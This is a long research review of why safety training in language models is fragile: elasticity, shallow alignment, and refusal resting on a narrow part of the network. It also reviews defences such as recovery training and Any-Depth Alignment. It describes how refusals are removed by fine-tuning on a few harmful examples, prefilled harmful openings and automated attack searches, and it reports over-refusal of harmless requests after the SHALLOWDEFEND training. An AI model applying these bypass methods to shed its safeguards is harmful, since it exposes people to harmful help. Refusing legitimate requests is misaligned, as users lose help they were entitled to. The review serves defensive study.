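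The type of example may also explain some of the movement. Bach and colleagues found that the examples with the largest gradients were mostly tasks with very short answers, which clash with an assistant's wordy style. Training on these examples could make a model sound more like a base model for reasons that have little to do with safety. The researchers also tested whether large-gradient examples push the weights back along the path that alignment training had taken, and found modest correlations, between 0.18 and 0.41, in parts of the last layer and none in the middle layers.

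### Does the theorem describe real training?

The theorem's proof assumes that the answers in every dataset follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few answers are very common and many are rare, and that this distribution has the same shape in every dataset. Ji and colleagues call this the main limitation of their theory. The assumption seems especially doubtful for safety data, since refusals repeat the same few phrases far more than web text does.

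Huang and colleagues prepared four versions of a safety dataset, ranging from one fixed refusal template to answers in many styles. Models trained on the more repetitive versions lost their safety faster from the same starting level, even when the later training used only Alpaca. Some of the fragility attributed to the small size of safety datasets in the elasticity account may therefore come from how repetitive they are.

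The factor of k is also only approximate. In the proof, the ratio is k divided by roughly α², where α describes the shape of the distribution and the proof assumes it is large. If α were 10, the ratio in the earlier example would be about 1,000 instead of 100,000, which is still large. Nobody has measured α for real training data.

Another problem is that, in the paper's theorem, the model moves away from its pretraining data rather than returning to it. Added data worsen the model's fit to both the pretraining data and the alignment data, though much more slowly for the pretraining data. In the version on the Peking University project page, the fit to pretraining data improves while the fit to alignment data worsens about k times as fast. This version does describe a return, but it assumes that the pretraining data already contain material like the alignment data and like the added data.

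The most serious objection is that models don't train on all their data at once. Suppose that 10% of the relevant pretraining text and all of the alignment data answer harmful requests with refusals. If there is 100,000 times as much of this pretraining text as alignment data (k = 100,000), refusals make up 10.0009% of the combined data. A model that fitted the combined data would refuse about one harmful request in ten, almost the same rate as without safety training. Real assistants refuse nearly all such requests, because safety training comes last and changes the weights without pretraining data to counter it.

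An attack with ten harmful examples would also change next to nothing in a pool of trillions of tokens, yet ten were enough to undo most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals in the experiment by Qi and colleagues. The formulas in the proof by Ji and colleagues also imply a small effect. As k increases, the rate at which the data lose their fit shrinks in proportion to 1/k for alignment data and 1/k² for pretraining data. Alignment data lose far more than pretraining data, but in this model both lose very little. The theorem can explain a sudden collapse of safety only if one assumes that recent training counts for much more than old training, and that assumption would also favour safety training over pretraining.

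The total amount of pretraining data may also not be the right number to use, because most of those two trillion tokens have nothing to do with how an assistant should answer a dangerous request. If only the relevant text counts, k could be much smaller, and it would depend on how often that text contains refusals.

### Is the pretrained state harmful?

Returning a model to its pretrained state makes it dangerous only if the pretrained model was dangerous. Bach and colleagues assume it was, because pretraining data usually lack safety constraints. That assumption was reasonable for GPT-2 and GPT-3, but recent base models often refuse harmful requests.

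In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) gave Olmo-3-7B-Base 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that merely sound unsafe, such as how to kill a Python process. They presented each request as a user's message to an assistant, collected eight answers to it, and had another model judge them. With nothing added to steer its answers, the base model refused 56.3% of the unsafe requests, gave harmful answers to 27.3%, and neither refused nor gave harmful answers to the rest. It refused only 5.5% of the safe requests. The model could already tell the two kinds of request apart fairly well before its developers trained it as an assistant.

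It probably learned this from its training data. For another part of their study, Wang and colleagues collected 1,800 documents from Olmo's pretraining sources and from mid-training, a later stage that uses more selective data. Each contained a paragraph that began with a phrase typical of refusals, such as "As an AI". Web pages now contain a lot of text by and about AI assistants, and developers also add model-written text on purpose. Huang and colleagues left Qwen3-8B-Base out of their safety measurements because the released version already included safety alignment. If data like these change the pretrained state, developers could also change it deliberately, and elasticity would then favour safety.

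Base models still differ widely in how often they refuse harmful requests. In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*, the Qwen base model refused nearly all of them, while the Ministral base model refused fewer than a third. Elasticity therefore predicts a different result for each family. Further training on harmless data might raise an Olmo assistant's share of harmful answers toward its base model's 27.3%, but shouldn't raise it much beyond that. A Qwen assistant should lose almost no safety, because the base model it returns to refuses nearly all harmful requests.

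The Qwen assistant that Bach and colleagues tested behaved differently. Its harmful compliance rose from 2.1% to 18.4% as its predictions moved toward its base model's. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different requests and perhaps different versions of Qwen. A base model's refusals also depend on how the request is laid out. But if that base model refuses as often as the other study found, a return to it can't explain most of the rise in harmful compliance.

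## The view that safety training changes mainly the first words of an answer

Elasticity explains the weakness of safety training by the small amount of data behind it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) offer another explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argue that safety training changes a model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of an answer, just enough to produce a refusal, and they call this shallow alignment. (Qi also led the 2023 study that fine-tuned models on ten harmful examples.) On this view, the assistant predicts text after the opening much as its base model would, so its safety can fail without the model having to return to its pretrained state. A deeply aligned model could still refuse after its answer had started harmfully.

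### Measuring the change one token at a time

Refusals are very uniform. On the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 study, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the assistant version of Gemma-7B began 96.7% with "I am unable". To find out how far the effect of training reaches beyond such openings, Qi and colleagues calculated the KL divergence between an assistant and its base model separately for each position in an answer:

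D = Σ p(v) × ln( p(v) / q(v) )

Here p(v) is the probability that the assistant gives to token v at that position, q(v) is the base model's probability for the same token, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero if the two models give every token the same probability.

For example, suppose an answer can start in only two ways. The assistant gives "I cannot" a probability of 98% and "Sure" 2%, while the base model gives them 30% and 70%. The divergence is 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.30) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.70), or about 1.09. Now suppose several harmful words are already in place. The assistant gives the next harmful word a probability of 85% and the base model gives it 90%, with the rest going to a refusal. The divergence is now about 0.012, roughly a ninetieth of its value at the start, which is the pattern a shallowly aligned model would show.

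To measure the divergence, the researchers used a GPT-3.5 Turbo model that had lost its safety training to produce harmful answers to the 330 requests, then fed those answers token by token to both models. In both the Llama and Gemma pairs, the two models diverged much more over the first few tokens than later. They note that Lin and colleagues had earlier found a similar decline in answers unrelated to safety. Shallowness may therefore be a general property of how assistants differ from base models.

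Fine-tuning on harmful examples also changes mainly the first tokens of an answer. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, harmful compliance rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The prediction errors were largest on the first tokens of the harmful answers, and the fine-tuned model also differed most from the original at those positions. If the rest of a harmful answer is already fairly probable, fine-tuning only has to make the opening probable, which would explain why so little training is enough.

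### The opening words work in both directions

One result in the same paper fits poorly with the idea that models are easier to push toward harm than away from it. The researchers set the first words of an answer and let the model write the rest, without changing any weights.

| Model | How the answer begins | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B base model | Model's own choice | 68.6% |
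| Llama-2-7B base model | "I apologize" | 14.4% |
| Llama-2-7B base model | "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Model's own choice | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | First 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | First 40 tokens of a harmful answer | 57.0% |

A short refusal phrase moved the base model 66.5 percentage points toward safety, while 40 harmful tokens moved the assistant 57 points toward harm. The Gemma base model moved further toward safety, from 85.4% to 1.0%. Because 0% has no finite log-odds, we can start the assistant at the 1.5% measured before fine-tuning. The 40 harmful tokens then changed the assistant's log-odds by +4.47, and the refusal phrase changed the first base model's by −4.62.

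The two pushes aren't perfectly matched. "I apologize, but I cannot" indicates what the whole answer will be, whereas the first five tokens of a harmful answer may be only the start of a heading. The base model had also never been trained to be harmful. Still, this comes closer to a two-way comparison than the fine-tuning studies did, and it shows no advantage for the push toward harm.

Shallow alignment can explain why a small push is enough to remove safety, but not why restoring it would take a larger one. If the opening words decide the outcome, a little training that makes refusals the likely opening should be enough to make a harmful model refuse. Any remaining advantage for harm would have to come from elsewhere, such as attackers' ability on some services to write the beginning of the model's answer themselves.

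### Why training stops near the surface

Qi and colleagues offer an informal explanation for why safety training changes mainly the first words of an answer. People who write training answers don't write refusals that begin with half a sentence of harmful instructions. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers, and once nearly all of them open with a refusal, hardly any harmful beginnings are left to penalise.

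Three later papers look for the cause in the gradients, which determine how much each part of a training answer changes the weights. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) start from a base model's tendency to continue whatever it has begun, which they call autoregressive consistency. They formally define it as the base model giving each token of an answer after a certain position a probability above 1 − ε, for some small ε.

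Suppose the training answer is a refusal. The base model gives the opening "I cannot" a low probability, but once those words are in place it can predict most of what follows. In supervised fine-tuning, the push on the correct token's logit is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. An opening word with a probability of 0.05 receives a push of 0.95, while a later word with a probability of 0.98 receives a push of 0.02. The early words therefore cause most of the change in the weights. The model still predicts the later words well after this update, so updates throughout training continue to act mainly on the opening. Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization. Their limit on how strongly the later predictions respond to a change in the weights is proportional to √(2ε).

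The proof describes an idealised model. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then settled at around 0.5. With ε at 0.5, √(2ε) equals 1, so the limit no longer guarantees that the later gradients are small. Lyu and colleagues therefore treat their measurement as support for a softer version of the assumption. The average could also combine almost certain tokens with tokens that had several plausible options, in which case the argument would hold for some later tokens and fail for others.

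Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on predictable text. Young proves that the training signal at a position equals the covariance between two quantities that depend on the token chosen there: the expected harm of the finished answer, and the change in the weights that would make that token more probable. The covariance is zero if either quantity is the same for every token. At the first position, "Sure" might lead to a harmful answer 90% of the time and "I cannot" only 2% of the time, so the signal is strong. Fifty tokens into a set of harmful instructions, the answer may turn out harmful 95% of the time whichever token comes next, so the signal is zero. Young calls the point at which the outcome is settled the harm horizon.

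*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a third, broader account, which attributes the shallowness of safety training to the structure of next-token training itself. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights behind them receive corrections from many positions. Later tokens depend on a longer context, which weakens their training signal. Safety training therefore remains unfinished in the later parts of an answer, where the base model's tendencies remain.

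The researchers looked for these preferences in base-favoured tokens, which are more probable under the base model than under the assistant. They found about 45 at the start of answers to harmful requests and 35 further on, compared with 30 and 25 for harmless requests. These counts are weak evidence for unfinished learning. Probabilities add up to one, so if training makes some tokens more likely, others must become less likely and count as base-favoured. Most of the base-favoured tokens they found were punctuation and formatting, and the comparison paired a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 assistant.

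In a second, more informative experiment, Bach and colleagues penalised tokens that the base model favoured more than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did, in proportion to the difference, while the Instruct model was writing. When the first four tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, the penalty cut harmful compliance from 47.5% to 0.2%. Because the penalty only exaggerates an existing difference between the two models, safety training must have had some effect beyond the opening, in the right direction but too weak on its own to change the outcome.

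The three accounts disagree about what would fix the problem. According to Lyu and colleagues, later tokens receive little training because they are easy to predict, so an answer with an unexpected turn in the middle should produce a strong training signal there. In Young's account, later tokens produce a signal only if the outcome is still open. Bach and colleagues suggest that next-token training is always weak at later positions, in which case even unusual answers should do little to change the model's behavior there. The success of training on answers that turn back from harm, described below, fits the first two accounts better.

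The training data may also contribute. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues found that the features that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones often appear in the early tokens. A model trained on such comparisons would have little to learn from the later tokens, even if gradients reached them well.

Lyu and colleagues found that harmful answers, like refusals, become easier to predict once they have begun. Fine-tuning on harmful data should therefore produce a change as shallow as the one from safety training, so this shallowness does not make harm easier to learn than safety.

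### Training an answer to turn back

Qi and colleagues tried to extend alignment past the first words of an answer by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on what they call safety recovery examples. They paired each of 256 harmful requests with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model on the refusal alone. The rest of the time, the training answer began with 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. They also mixed in harmless instructions with the model's original answers, to keep the rest of its behaviour unchanged.

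After this training, the model complied with harmful requests 4.5% of the time when given the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, down from 57.0%. It also resisted attacks it had not trained on better than before. An automated search for text that defeats refusals succeeded on 18.4% of requests, down from 36.5%, and varying the sampling settings succeeded on 11.3%, down from 54.9%. A measure of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Evidently, a few hundred well-chosen examples can make a model much safer when it has room to improve.

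Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found limits to this protection in *Any-Depth Alignment* by supplying much longer harmful beginnings. After 500 harmful tokens, a Gemma-2-9B assistant with recovery training refused between 47.0% and 61.3% of requests on each of four lists, while the ordinary assistant refused at most 1.3%. Fine-tuning the recovery-trained model on harmless Alpaca instructions for only 50 steps cut its refusal rate at a depth of 100 tokens from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues, by contrast, had found that recovery training made Llama-2 more durable under harmless fine-tuning. The two results can both be right, because the studies used different models and Zhang and colleagues tested refusal deep inside a harmful answer.

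Lyu and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They placed a short harmful passage in the middle of a refusal and let the model continue. In Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B, this produced harmful answers more than 75% of the time, even though the refusal's opening was intact. They then gave Llama-2-7B-Chat three kinds of further training. The table shows harmful compliance after passages of 25 and 100 tokens.

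| Further training | Harmful passage at the start, 25 / 100 tokens | Harmful passage inside a refusal, 25 / 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% / 84.3% | 76.6% / 85.8% |
| Turning back from a harmful start | 3.8% / 20.9% | 18.4% / 34.3% |
| Turning back from a harmful passage inside a refusal | 6.5% / 21.2% | 2.7% / 5.9% |

For the last row, the researchers tried 32 positions in each refusal and trained on the one where the model most favoured continuing the harmful text. This method worked best against passages inside a refusal and about as well as recovery training against the longer harmful starts.

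These results change the explanation somewhat. The first words matter because the model continues the text in front of it, and a later passage can redirect the answer for the same reason. Ordinary safety training has its largest effect on the first few tokens, but an answer can also go wrong after them.

### Holding the first tokens in place

If harmful fine-tuning works by changing the opening tokens, preventing that change should preserve safety. Qi and colleagues tested this with a modified fine-tuning method. It multiplies the usual gradient at each position by a weight:

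w = 2σ(β × Δ), where Δ = ln(original probability) − ln(current probability)

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the restriction. At the start of fine-tuning, the two probabilities are equal and w is 1, so training proceeds normally. If a token's probability then rises from 1% to 10%, w falls to about 0.02 when β is 2, but only to 0.89 when β is 0.1. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. The restriction therefore keeps the opening almost unchanged but leaves the rest of the answer fairly free to change.

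After ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, harmful compliance reached 88.9% in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 81.6% in Gemma, compared with 4.6% and 1.9% with the restriction. The restriction also reduced accidental loss of safety. Training Llama-2 to summarise conversations raised harmful compliance to 23.4% normally and to 3.2% with the restriction, while the summaries scored almost as well. The restriction reduced performance more in school mathematics, where Llama-2's accuracy after training was 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

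This is some of the best evidence for the shallow account, because intervening on the opening tokens largely prevented the harm. However, the rates come from ordinary requests, so they don't show what the protected models would do after a harmful opening. The restriction also works only if the company that owns the model runs the fine-tuning, since someone who has downloaded the weights can train without it. Research on tamper resistance addresses this problem.

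### Detecting harm later in the answer

Zhang and colleagues' method, Any-Depth Alignment, instead leaves the model's weights unchanged. In a chat model's input, a marker opens each assistant turn. Refusals in training come straight after this marker, so the researchers suspected that the model's assessment of harm had become tied to it. Their method reinserts the marker at intervals while the model writes and lets the model produce up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the answer.

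In Gemma-2-9B, adding the extra marker after 500 harmful tokens raised refusal rates from 0–1.3% to 79.2–93.6% across the four request lists. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, normally refused less than 25% of the time after 100 harmful tokens. With the extra marker, it refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens. A few inserted tokens can therefore make a model refuse partway through a harmful answer, so inserted text can shift a model either toward harm or away from it.

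A second version uses a simple classifier on the model's internal activations at the inserted marker to detect whether the text so far is harmful, so the model doesn't need to write anything. In the Gemma test, the classifier caught at least 99.7% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged at most 1.8% of answers on each harmless benchmark. It still worked at a depth of 100 tokens after 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, and it caught about 90% of harmful answers after fine-tuning on harmful data.

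The information that an answer is harmful therefore seems to persist much further into the answer than the tendency to refuse, and it even survives training that removes refusals. The shallow part may be the link between that information and refusal. But the classifier was trained on about 30,000 labelled conversations, so its success shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it. Using the method as a defence also requires control of the software that runs the model, and a few harmful words may reach the user before the defence acts.

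### Making the decision explicit

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, make use of the shallowness of safety training rather than try to correct it. They reason that if a short opening passage determines the rest of the answer, developers should put a deliberate decision there. Their model first writes an assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, then the reply. In the simpler version, reinforcement learning rewards the model when its decision matches the known nature of the conversation, so no judge has to read the reply.

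The tests used conversations that spread a harmful request over several turns. Across five benchmarks, the average rate of safe answers rose from 59.9% before training to 90.4% afterwards for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. The models also refused many more harmless requests. On one set of requests that only sound unsafe, refusals rose from 30.0% to 54.4% for Llama and from 15.6% to 56.8% for Qwen. The paper describes the loss of helpfulness as modest, but both models refused more than half of this set after training, so they had lost a good deal of their ability to tell such harmless requests from harmful ones.

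Ma and colleagues also overwrote the decision with the opposite one on the last turn of 104 harmful conversations. A forced refusal made even the untrained versions of both models safe every time. A forced decision to comply made the untrained versions much less safe, but the trained versions stayed far safer than that. Training had therefore changed the reply as well as the decision. But when the researchers followed a forced refusal with the beginning of a harmful answer, trained Llama did well when that beginning was short and became gradually less safe as it got longer. Trained Qwen did little better than its untrained version when the beginning was long.

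### Do reasoning models fit the account?

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, in which they could identify a request as harmful. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested four such models from the Qwen, Olmo, Phi and GPT-OSS families and found that the decision whether to refuse mostly isn't spread over this long text.

Researchers trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model would finally refuse or comply from its internal state at the first token of its reasoning. Given one refusal and one compliance, the classifier would rank them correctly 84% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The first word itself predicted the outcome much less well. The researchers then cut the reasoning off after its first fifth and had the model answer eight times from that point. The answers nearly always agreed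 on whether to refuse. On a scale where an even split between refusal and compliance scores 1, the average disagreement was below 0.2, about the score for a 95-to-5 split.

Much of the apparent deliberation also had no detectable effect. Between 15% and 34% of the reasoning texts switched at least once between leaning toward refusal and leaning toward compliance, but 71% to 92% of these switches made no statistically significant difference to the final answer. Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of requests, and no model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three models complied more often with both kinds, and GPT-OSS refused both more often.

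Reasoning models thus fit one part of the shallow account, since they commit to a decision early and later text rarely overturns it. But an early decision isn't necessarily superficial. When a request is plainly harmful, the request alone may give a model enough information to decide, and Ri and colleagues accept that an early decision can be correct. Their classifier also predicts the outcome from the model's state, but this doesn't show that changing the state would change the outcome. It remains open whether reasoning helps when the first judgement is wrong, though in these results it seldom does.

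In other reasoning models, the decision about whether to refuse seems to change later. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked a measure of the tendency to refuse through the reasoning text. In poorly aligned models, it dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer, and cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller. Phi and Qwen3 models showed little or no drop. Ri and colleagues found an early, stable decision, but two of the four models they tested come from these families, so their finding may not extend to less well-aligned models. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that the models it studied became less safe only when reasoning was switched on, and it proposes training them to make the safety decision before they start reasoning.

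Bach and colleagues made Qwen3-8B much safer by training it to suppress base-favoured tokens, but the model's written deliberation about safety seems to have had little to do with the improvement. They supplied harmful openings for its answers to 384 requests, before and after the training. The number of answers that explicitly weighed safety rose from 145 to 231, and the harmful share of these fell from 94% to 15%. Among answers that didn't weigh safety, the harmful share fell by a similar amount, from 97% to 18%. Bach and colleagues nevertheless believe that deeper alignment makes the reasoning itself more useful.

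## The view that safety rests on a narrow part of the network

The shallow account traces the weakness of safety training to the first words of an answer. Another explanation is that refusal depends on a few directions in a model's activations, or on a small share of its weights, whereas the ability to help with harmful requests draws on knowledge spread throughout the network. Almost any disturbance could then damage refusal and leave that ability intact.

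### One direction and 3% of the weights

This view's main support came from two findings in 2024. Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. Strengthening that direction makes the model refuse, and suppressing it makes the model comply. Wei and colleagues found that removing a specific 3% of the weights made safety collapse, while removing a random 3% had almost no effect, according to *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Later work cited in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* found that several directions contribute to refusal, so "narrow" now means a few directions rather than one.

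Narrowness alone doesn't explain why models would be easier to push toward harm than away from it. If a few directions control refusal, a small push along them should restore it as easily as a small push the other way removes it, and the refusal direction can in fact be used to do both. The view needs a second premise, that a model complies by default and refuses only when a particular mechanism is active. Random damage to that mechanism would then usually produce compliance. Testing this premise would require applying the same unrelated disturbance to a model trained to comply with everything and seeing whether it started refusing.

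### Why harmless training might drift into sensitive directions

If only a few directions in the space of weights matter for safety, it is puzzling that harmless fine-tuning moves the weights along them. In a network with 7 billion weights, any ten given directions account on average for only one 700-millionth of a random change's squared length. Springer and colleagues reply that training doesn't change the weights at random, and that its path can curve toward the sensitive directions later even if it misses them at first.

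They measure the loss of alignment as the KL divergence between the original model's answers to safety prompts and the fine-tuned model's answers. Close to the original weights, moving a distance a along one direction costs about

loss = ½ × λ × a²

where λ is the curvature in that direction, or how sharply the model's answers change as the weights move. If one direction has 10,000 times the curvature of another, a step a hundredth as long does the same damage. The theory assumes that a few directions have high curvature, that the first training step hardly touches them, and that the slope of the training loss then changes so that later steps turn toward them.

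A toy model with two weights, x and y, illustrates the last assumption. Suppose refusal depends only on y, and fine-tuning minimises

L = −x − c × x × y

Both weights start at zero. At that point raising x lowers the training loss and changing y makes no difference, so the first step moves only x. Once x is above zero, raising y lowers the loss too, and training starts to move y at a speed of about c × x. After a time t, x is roughly t and y is roughly ½ct². Putting this y into the formula for the loss of alignment gives

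loss = λ × c² × t⁴ / 8

Doubling the training time makes y four times as large and the loss of alignment 16 times as large. Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this fourth-power law, which would explain why safety can seem stable for a while and then fail quickly.

The law gives a minimum loss only for early training, and only if all its conditions hold. If the first step already overlaps noticeably with the sensitive directions, the loss grows with the square of time, which is faster at the start. If the overlap is tiny but not zero, the proof doesn't guarantee any loss until training has run for a while. The proof also assumes that the original model meets its safety targets perfectly, though the researchers say weaker assumptions would do. KL divergence counts a reworded refusal as a loss even if the model is just as safe. The mathematics isn't specific to refusal, so a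 model trained to comply would lose its compliance in the same way if that compliance depended on a few sharply curved directions.

Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory. As it predicts, a few directions accounted for most of the curvature they measured. They then fine-tuned two small assistants on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score, which measures how far training had moved the weights along sensitive directions. A judge rated the models' answers to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. Training all the weights of LLaMA-3.2-3B on three ordinary datasets raised its rating from 1.11 to between 1.38 and 1.77, while training on openly harmful data raised it to 4.51. Two sets of bad advice, and 100 harmless instructions chosen because they change the weights much as harmful examples do, raised it to between 3.65 and 3.82.

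The overlap score separated the dangerous datasets from the ordinary ones, except for the 100 chosen instructions. These were the only dangerous examples with harmless content, which makes them the most important case for the theory to explain. The score also had no clear relation to harm under LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small set of added weights. LoRA training on conversation summaries or school mathematics left the LLaMA model's rating at 1.10, although Springer and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning unavoidably causes some loss of alignment. Because the score covers only the total movement, these comparisons don't test whether that loss grows with the fourth power of time.

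### Does safety training flatten the geometry?

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report results in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that seem to contradict this account. They gave released Llama and Qwen assistants extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 refusals. In most layers, the larger set lowered the curvature for refusals to about a hundredth of its value before that training. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless Alpaca examples then raised the curvature again, mainly near the output. In one part of the last layer it rose by a factor of 11.2, compared with 1.2 for science questions in a similar model trained to answer them.

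The flatter models were hardly any safer after fine-tuning. The table shows harmful compliance and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, before and after training all the weights on the 100 harmless examples.

| Model | Harmful compliance | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, as released | 6.2% → 75.4% | 68.6% → 55.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 256 extra refusals | 0% → 85.7% | 66.5% → 52.5% |
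| Llama-3.1-8B, 10,000 extra refusals | 0% → 59.6% | 63.1% → 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, as released | 7.3% → 63.6% | 74.3% → 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 256 extra refusals | 0% → 72.4% | 74.0% → 70.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 10,000 extra refusals | 0% → 67.5% | 73.7% → 68.7% |

Guo and colleagues call this asymmetric fragility, because safety collapsed while general ability declined much less. The Qwen results fit that description well, but the Llama results fit it less well. Guessing alone scores 25% on MMLU, and the Llama model trained with 10,000 extra refusals lost about 16 of the 38 points it had above that level, so the training damaged much more than refusal.

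One explanation for the collapse is a failure of routing, in which the network still recognises a harmful request but the layers near the output no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. In the tokens that each layer favoured, signs of refusal still grew stronger toward the end of the fine-tuned network, but signs of compliance grew even stronger. Starting the answer with a short apology also cut harmful compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with 10,000 extra refusals.

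In another test, copying the last layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusal. This is weaker evidence about where the damage occurred. The last layer's activations depend on every earlier layer and almost directly determine the next token, so copying them should transfer most of the behaviour whichever layers were damaged.

The same study comes closest to testing whether refusal is narrower than other abilities. On average, the most sensitive direction accounted for 49.1% of the curvature that Guo and colleagues measured for refusals and 27.1% for science questions. By another estimate, refusals depended on about eight directions and science questions on about 11, a much smaller difference. Refusals also resemble one another more than answers to science questions do, so their gradients would probably be more alike even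 if the network handled both in the same way. Neither estimate measures the ability to give harmful help. That ability is plausibly spread widely through the network, because it relies on the same chemistry, programming and writing as harmless help, but the measurements don't establish this.

### Can the two accounts both be right?

The two studies largely measure different things. Springer and colleagues examined whether a few directions dominate the curvature, and Guo and colleagues found the same pattern. The studies appear to conflict over the size of the curvature. If the loss of alignment is proportional to λ, a hundredfold drop in curvature should have made the safety-trained models far harder to damage, but it didn't.

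Part of the answer may be how Guo and colleagues estimated the curvature. They squared the gradients on refusals from the dataset they had used for safety training, and these gradients shrink as a model learns to predict the refusals. If the probability of a refusal token rises from 90% to 99%, the gradient for that token falls from 0.10 to 0.01, and its square falls a hundredfold. The true curvature would fall only about ninefold if there were just two possible tokens. Much of the flattening could therefore reflect only that the model had learned its training examples, and the later sharpening could reflect only that it had begun to unlearn them. In that case the sharpening is a sign of the lost safety and may not be its cause.

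The studies also seem to disagree about which data are dangerous. Earlier researchers had blamed a minority of harmless examples whose gradients conflict with safety, pushing the weights much as harmful examples would. Guo and colleagues write that random, high-conflict and low-conflict examples all break safety to a comparable degree, but in five of their six comparisons on the Llama models, low-conflict examples did less damage than random ones. Harmful compliance was between 52.7% and 70.6% after low-conflict training and between 63.4% and 83.0% after random training. The researchers report no rates for high-conflict examples in these comparisons.

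Still, a rate above 50% after training on the least conflicting examples is a serious loss of safety, and it's roughly what Springer and colleagues would expect. Their theory addresses low-conflict data, where the first step looks safe and the damage comes later. The results also fit the simpler explanation that training all the weights this hard disrupts many things at once. In the Llama model with 10,000 extra refusals, harmful compliance after 100 examples was 11.0% with LoRA, which restricts how the weights can change, and 59.6% with ordinary training. With LoRA, it rose to 31.2% after 5,000 examples.

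### When harmless steering weakens refusal

Steering vectors offer a more direct test because they change a model's activations without training. In *Steering Externalities* (2026), Xiong, He and colleagues used a vector meant to make models answer in JSON, a standard format for structured data. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, it raised the share of valid JSON from 61% to 74%, but it also raised harmful compliance on 400 plain requests, with no attempt to trick the model, from 0% to 11.5%. Less surprisingly, a second vector meant to reduce needless refusals raised harmful compliance in Llama-3-8B from 2% to 38.5%.

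The JSON result can be explained without a narrow safety region. Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the model's predictions most over the first few tokens. Requiring an answer to start with a bracket prevents the model from starting with an apology, so the shallow account predicts some of the same damage.

Harmless steering can also make a model safer. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tested six models with vectors for traits such as sycophancy, self-awareness and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. Without an attack, steering usually changed harmful compliance by less than 15 percentage points. Under simple attacks, some vectors raised it by as much as 57 points and others lowered it by as much as 50. Sycophancy vectors generally raised it, while vectors for coordination with other AIs lowered it. In five of the six models, vectors that pointed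 further along the refusal direction were associated with lower harmful compliance under one attack, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95. The smallest model showed no such relation. A disturbance can therefore make a model more or less safe, depending on how it happens to line up with the refusal direction.

The refusal direction predicts these side effects better than it accounts for them. When the researchers removed the part of each vector that lay along it, the average change in harmful compliance shrank by only 11% to 25%. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, therefore had an algorithm search for a better direction to remove. They call this a rank-one correction because it takes out a single direction r:

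corrected vector = v − (r · v) × r

The algorithm chose r to restore refusals of harmful requests while keeping the vector's intended effect and limiting refusals of harmless requests. The table shows harmful compliance averaged over three steered traits and seven test settings, six of which used attacks.

| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
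| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The corrected vectors kept between 88% and 113% of the intended effect on average, and they raised false refusals on requests that only sound harmful by at most about four percentage points over the original steering. Most of the loss of safety could therefore be removed while keeping the trait. In one test, removing two, four or eight directions gave no better overall balance than removing one. This supports the view that a narrow part of the activations matters a great deal, but not that the known refusal direction is that part. Both Qwen models also complied with harmful requests less often after the correction than they did without steering, so the correction probably added some pressure to refuse as well as undoing the damage.

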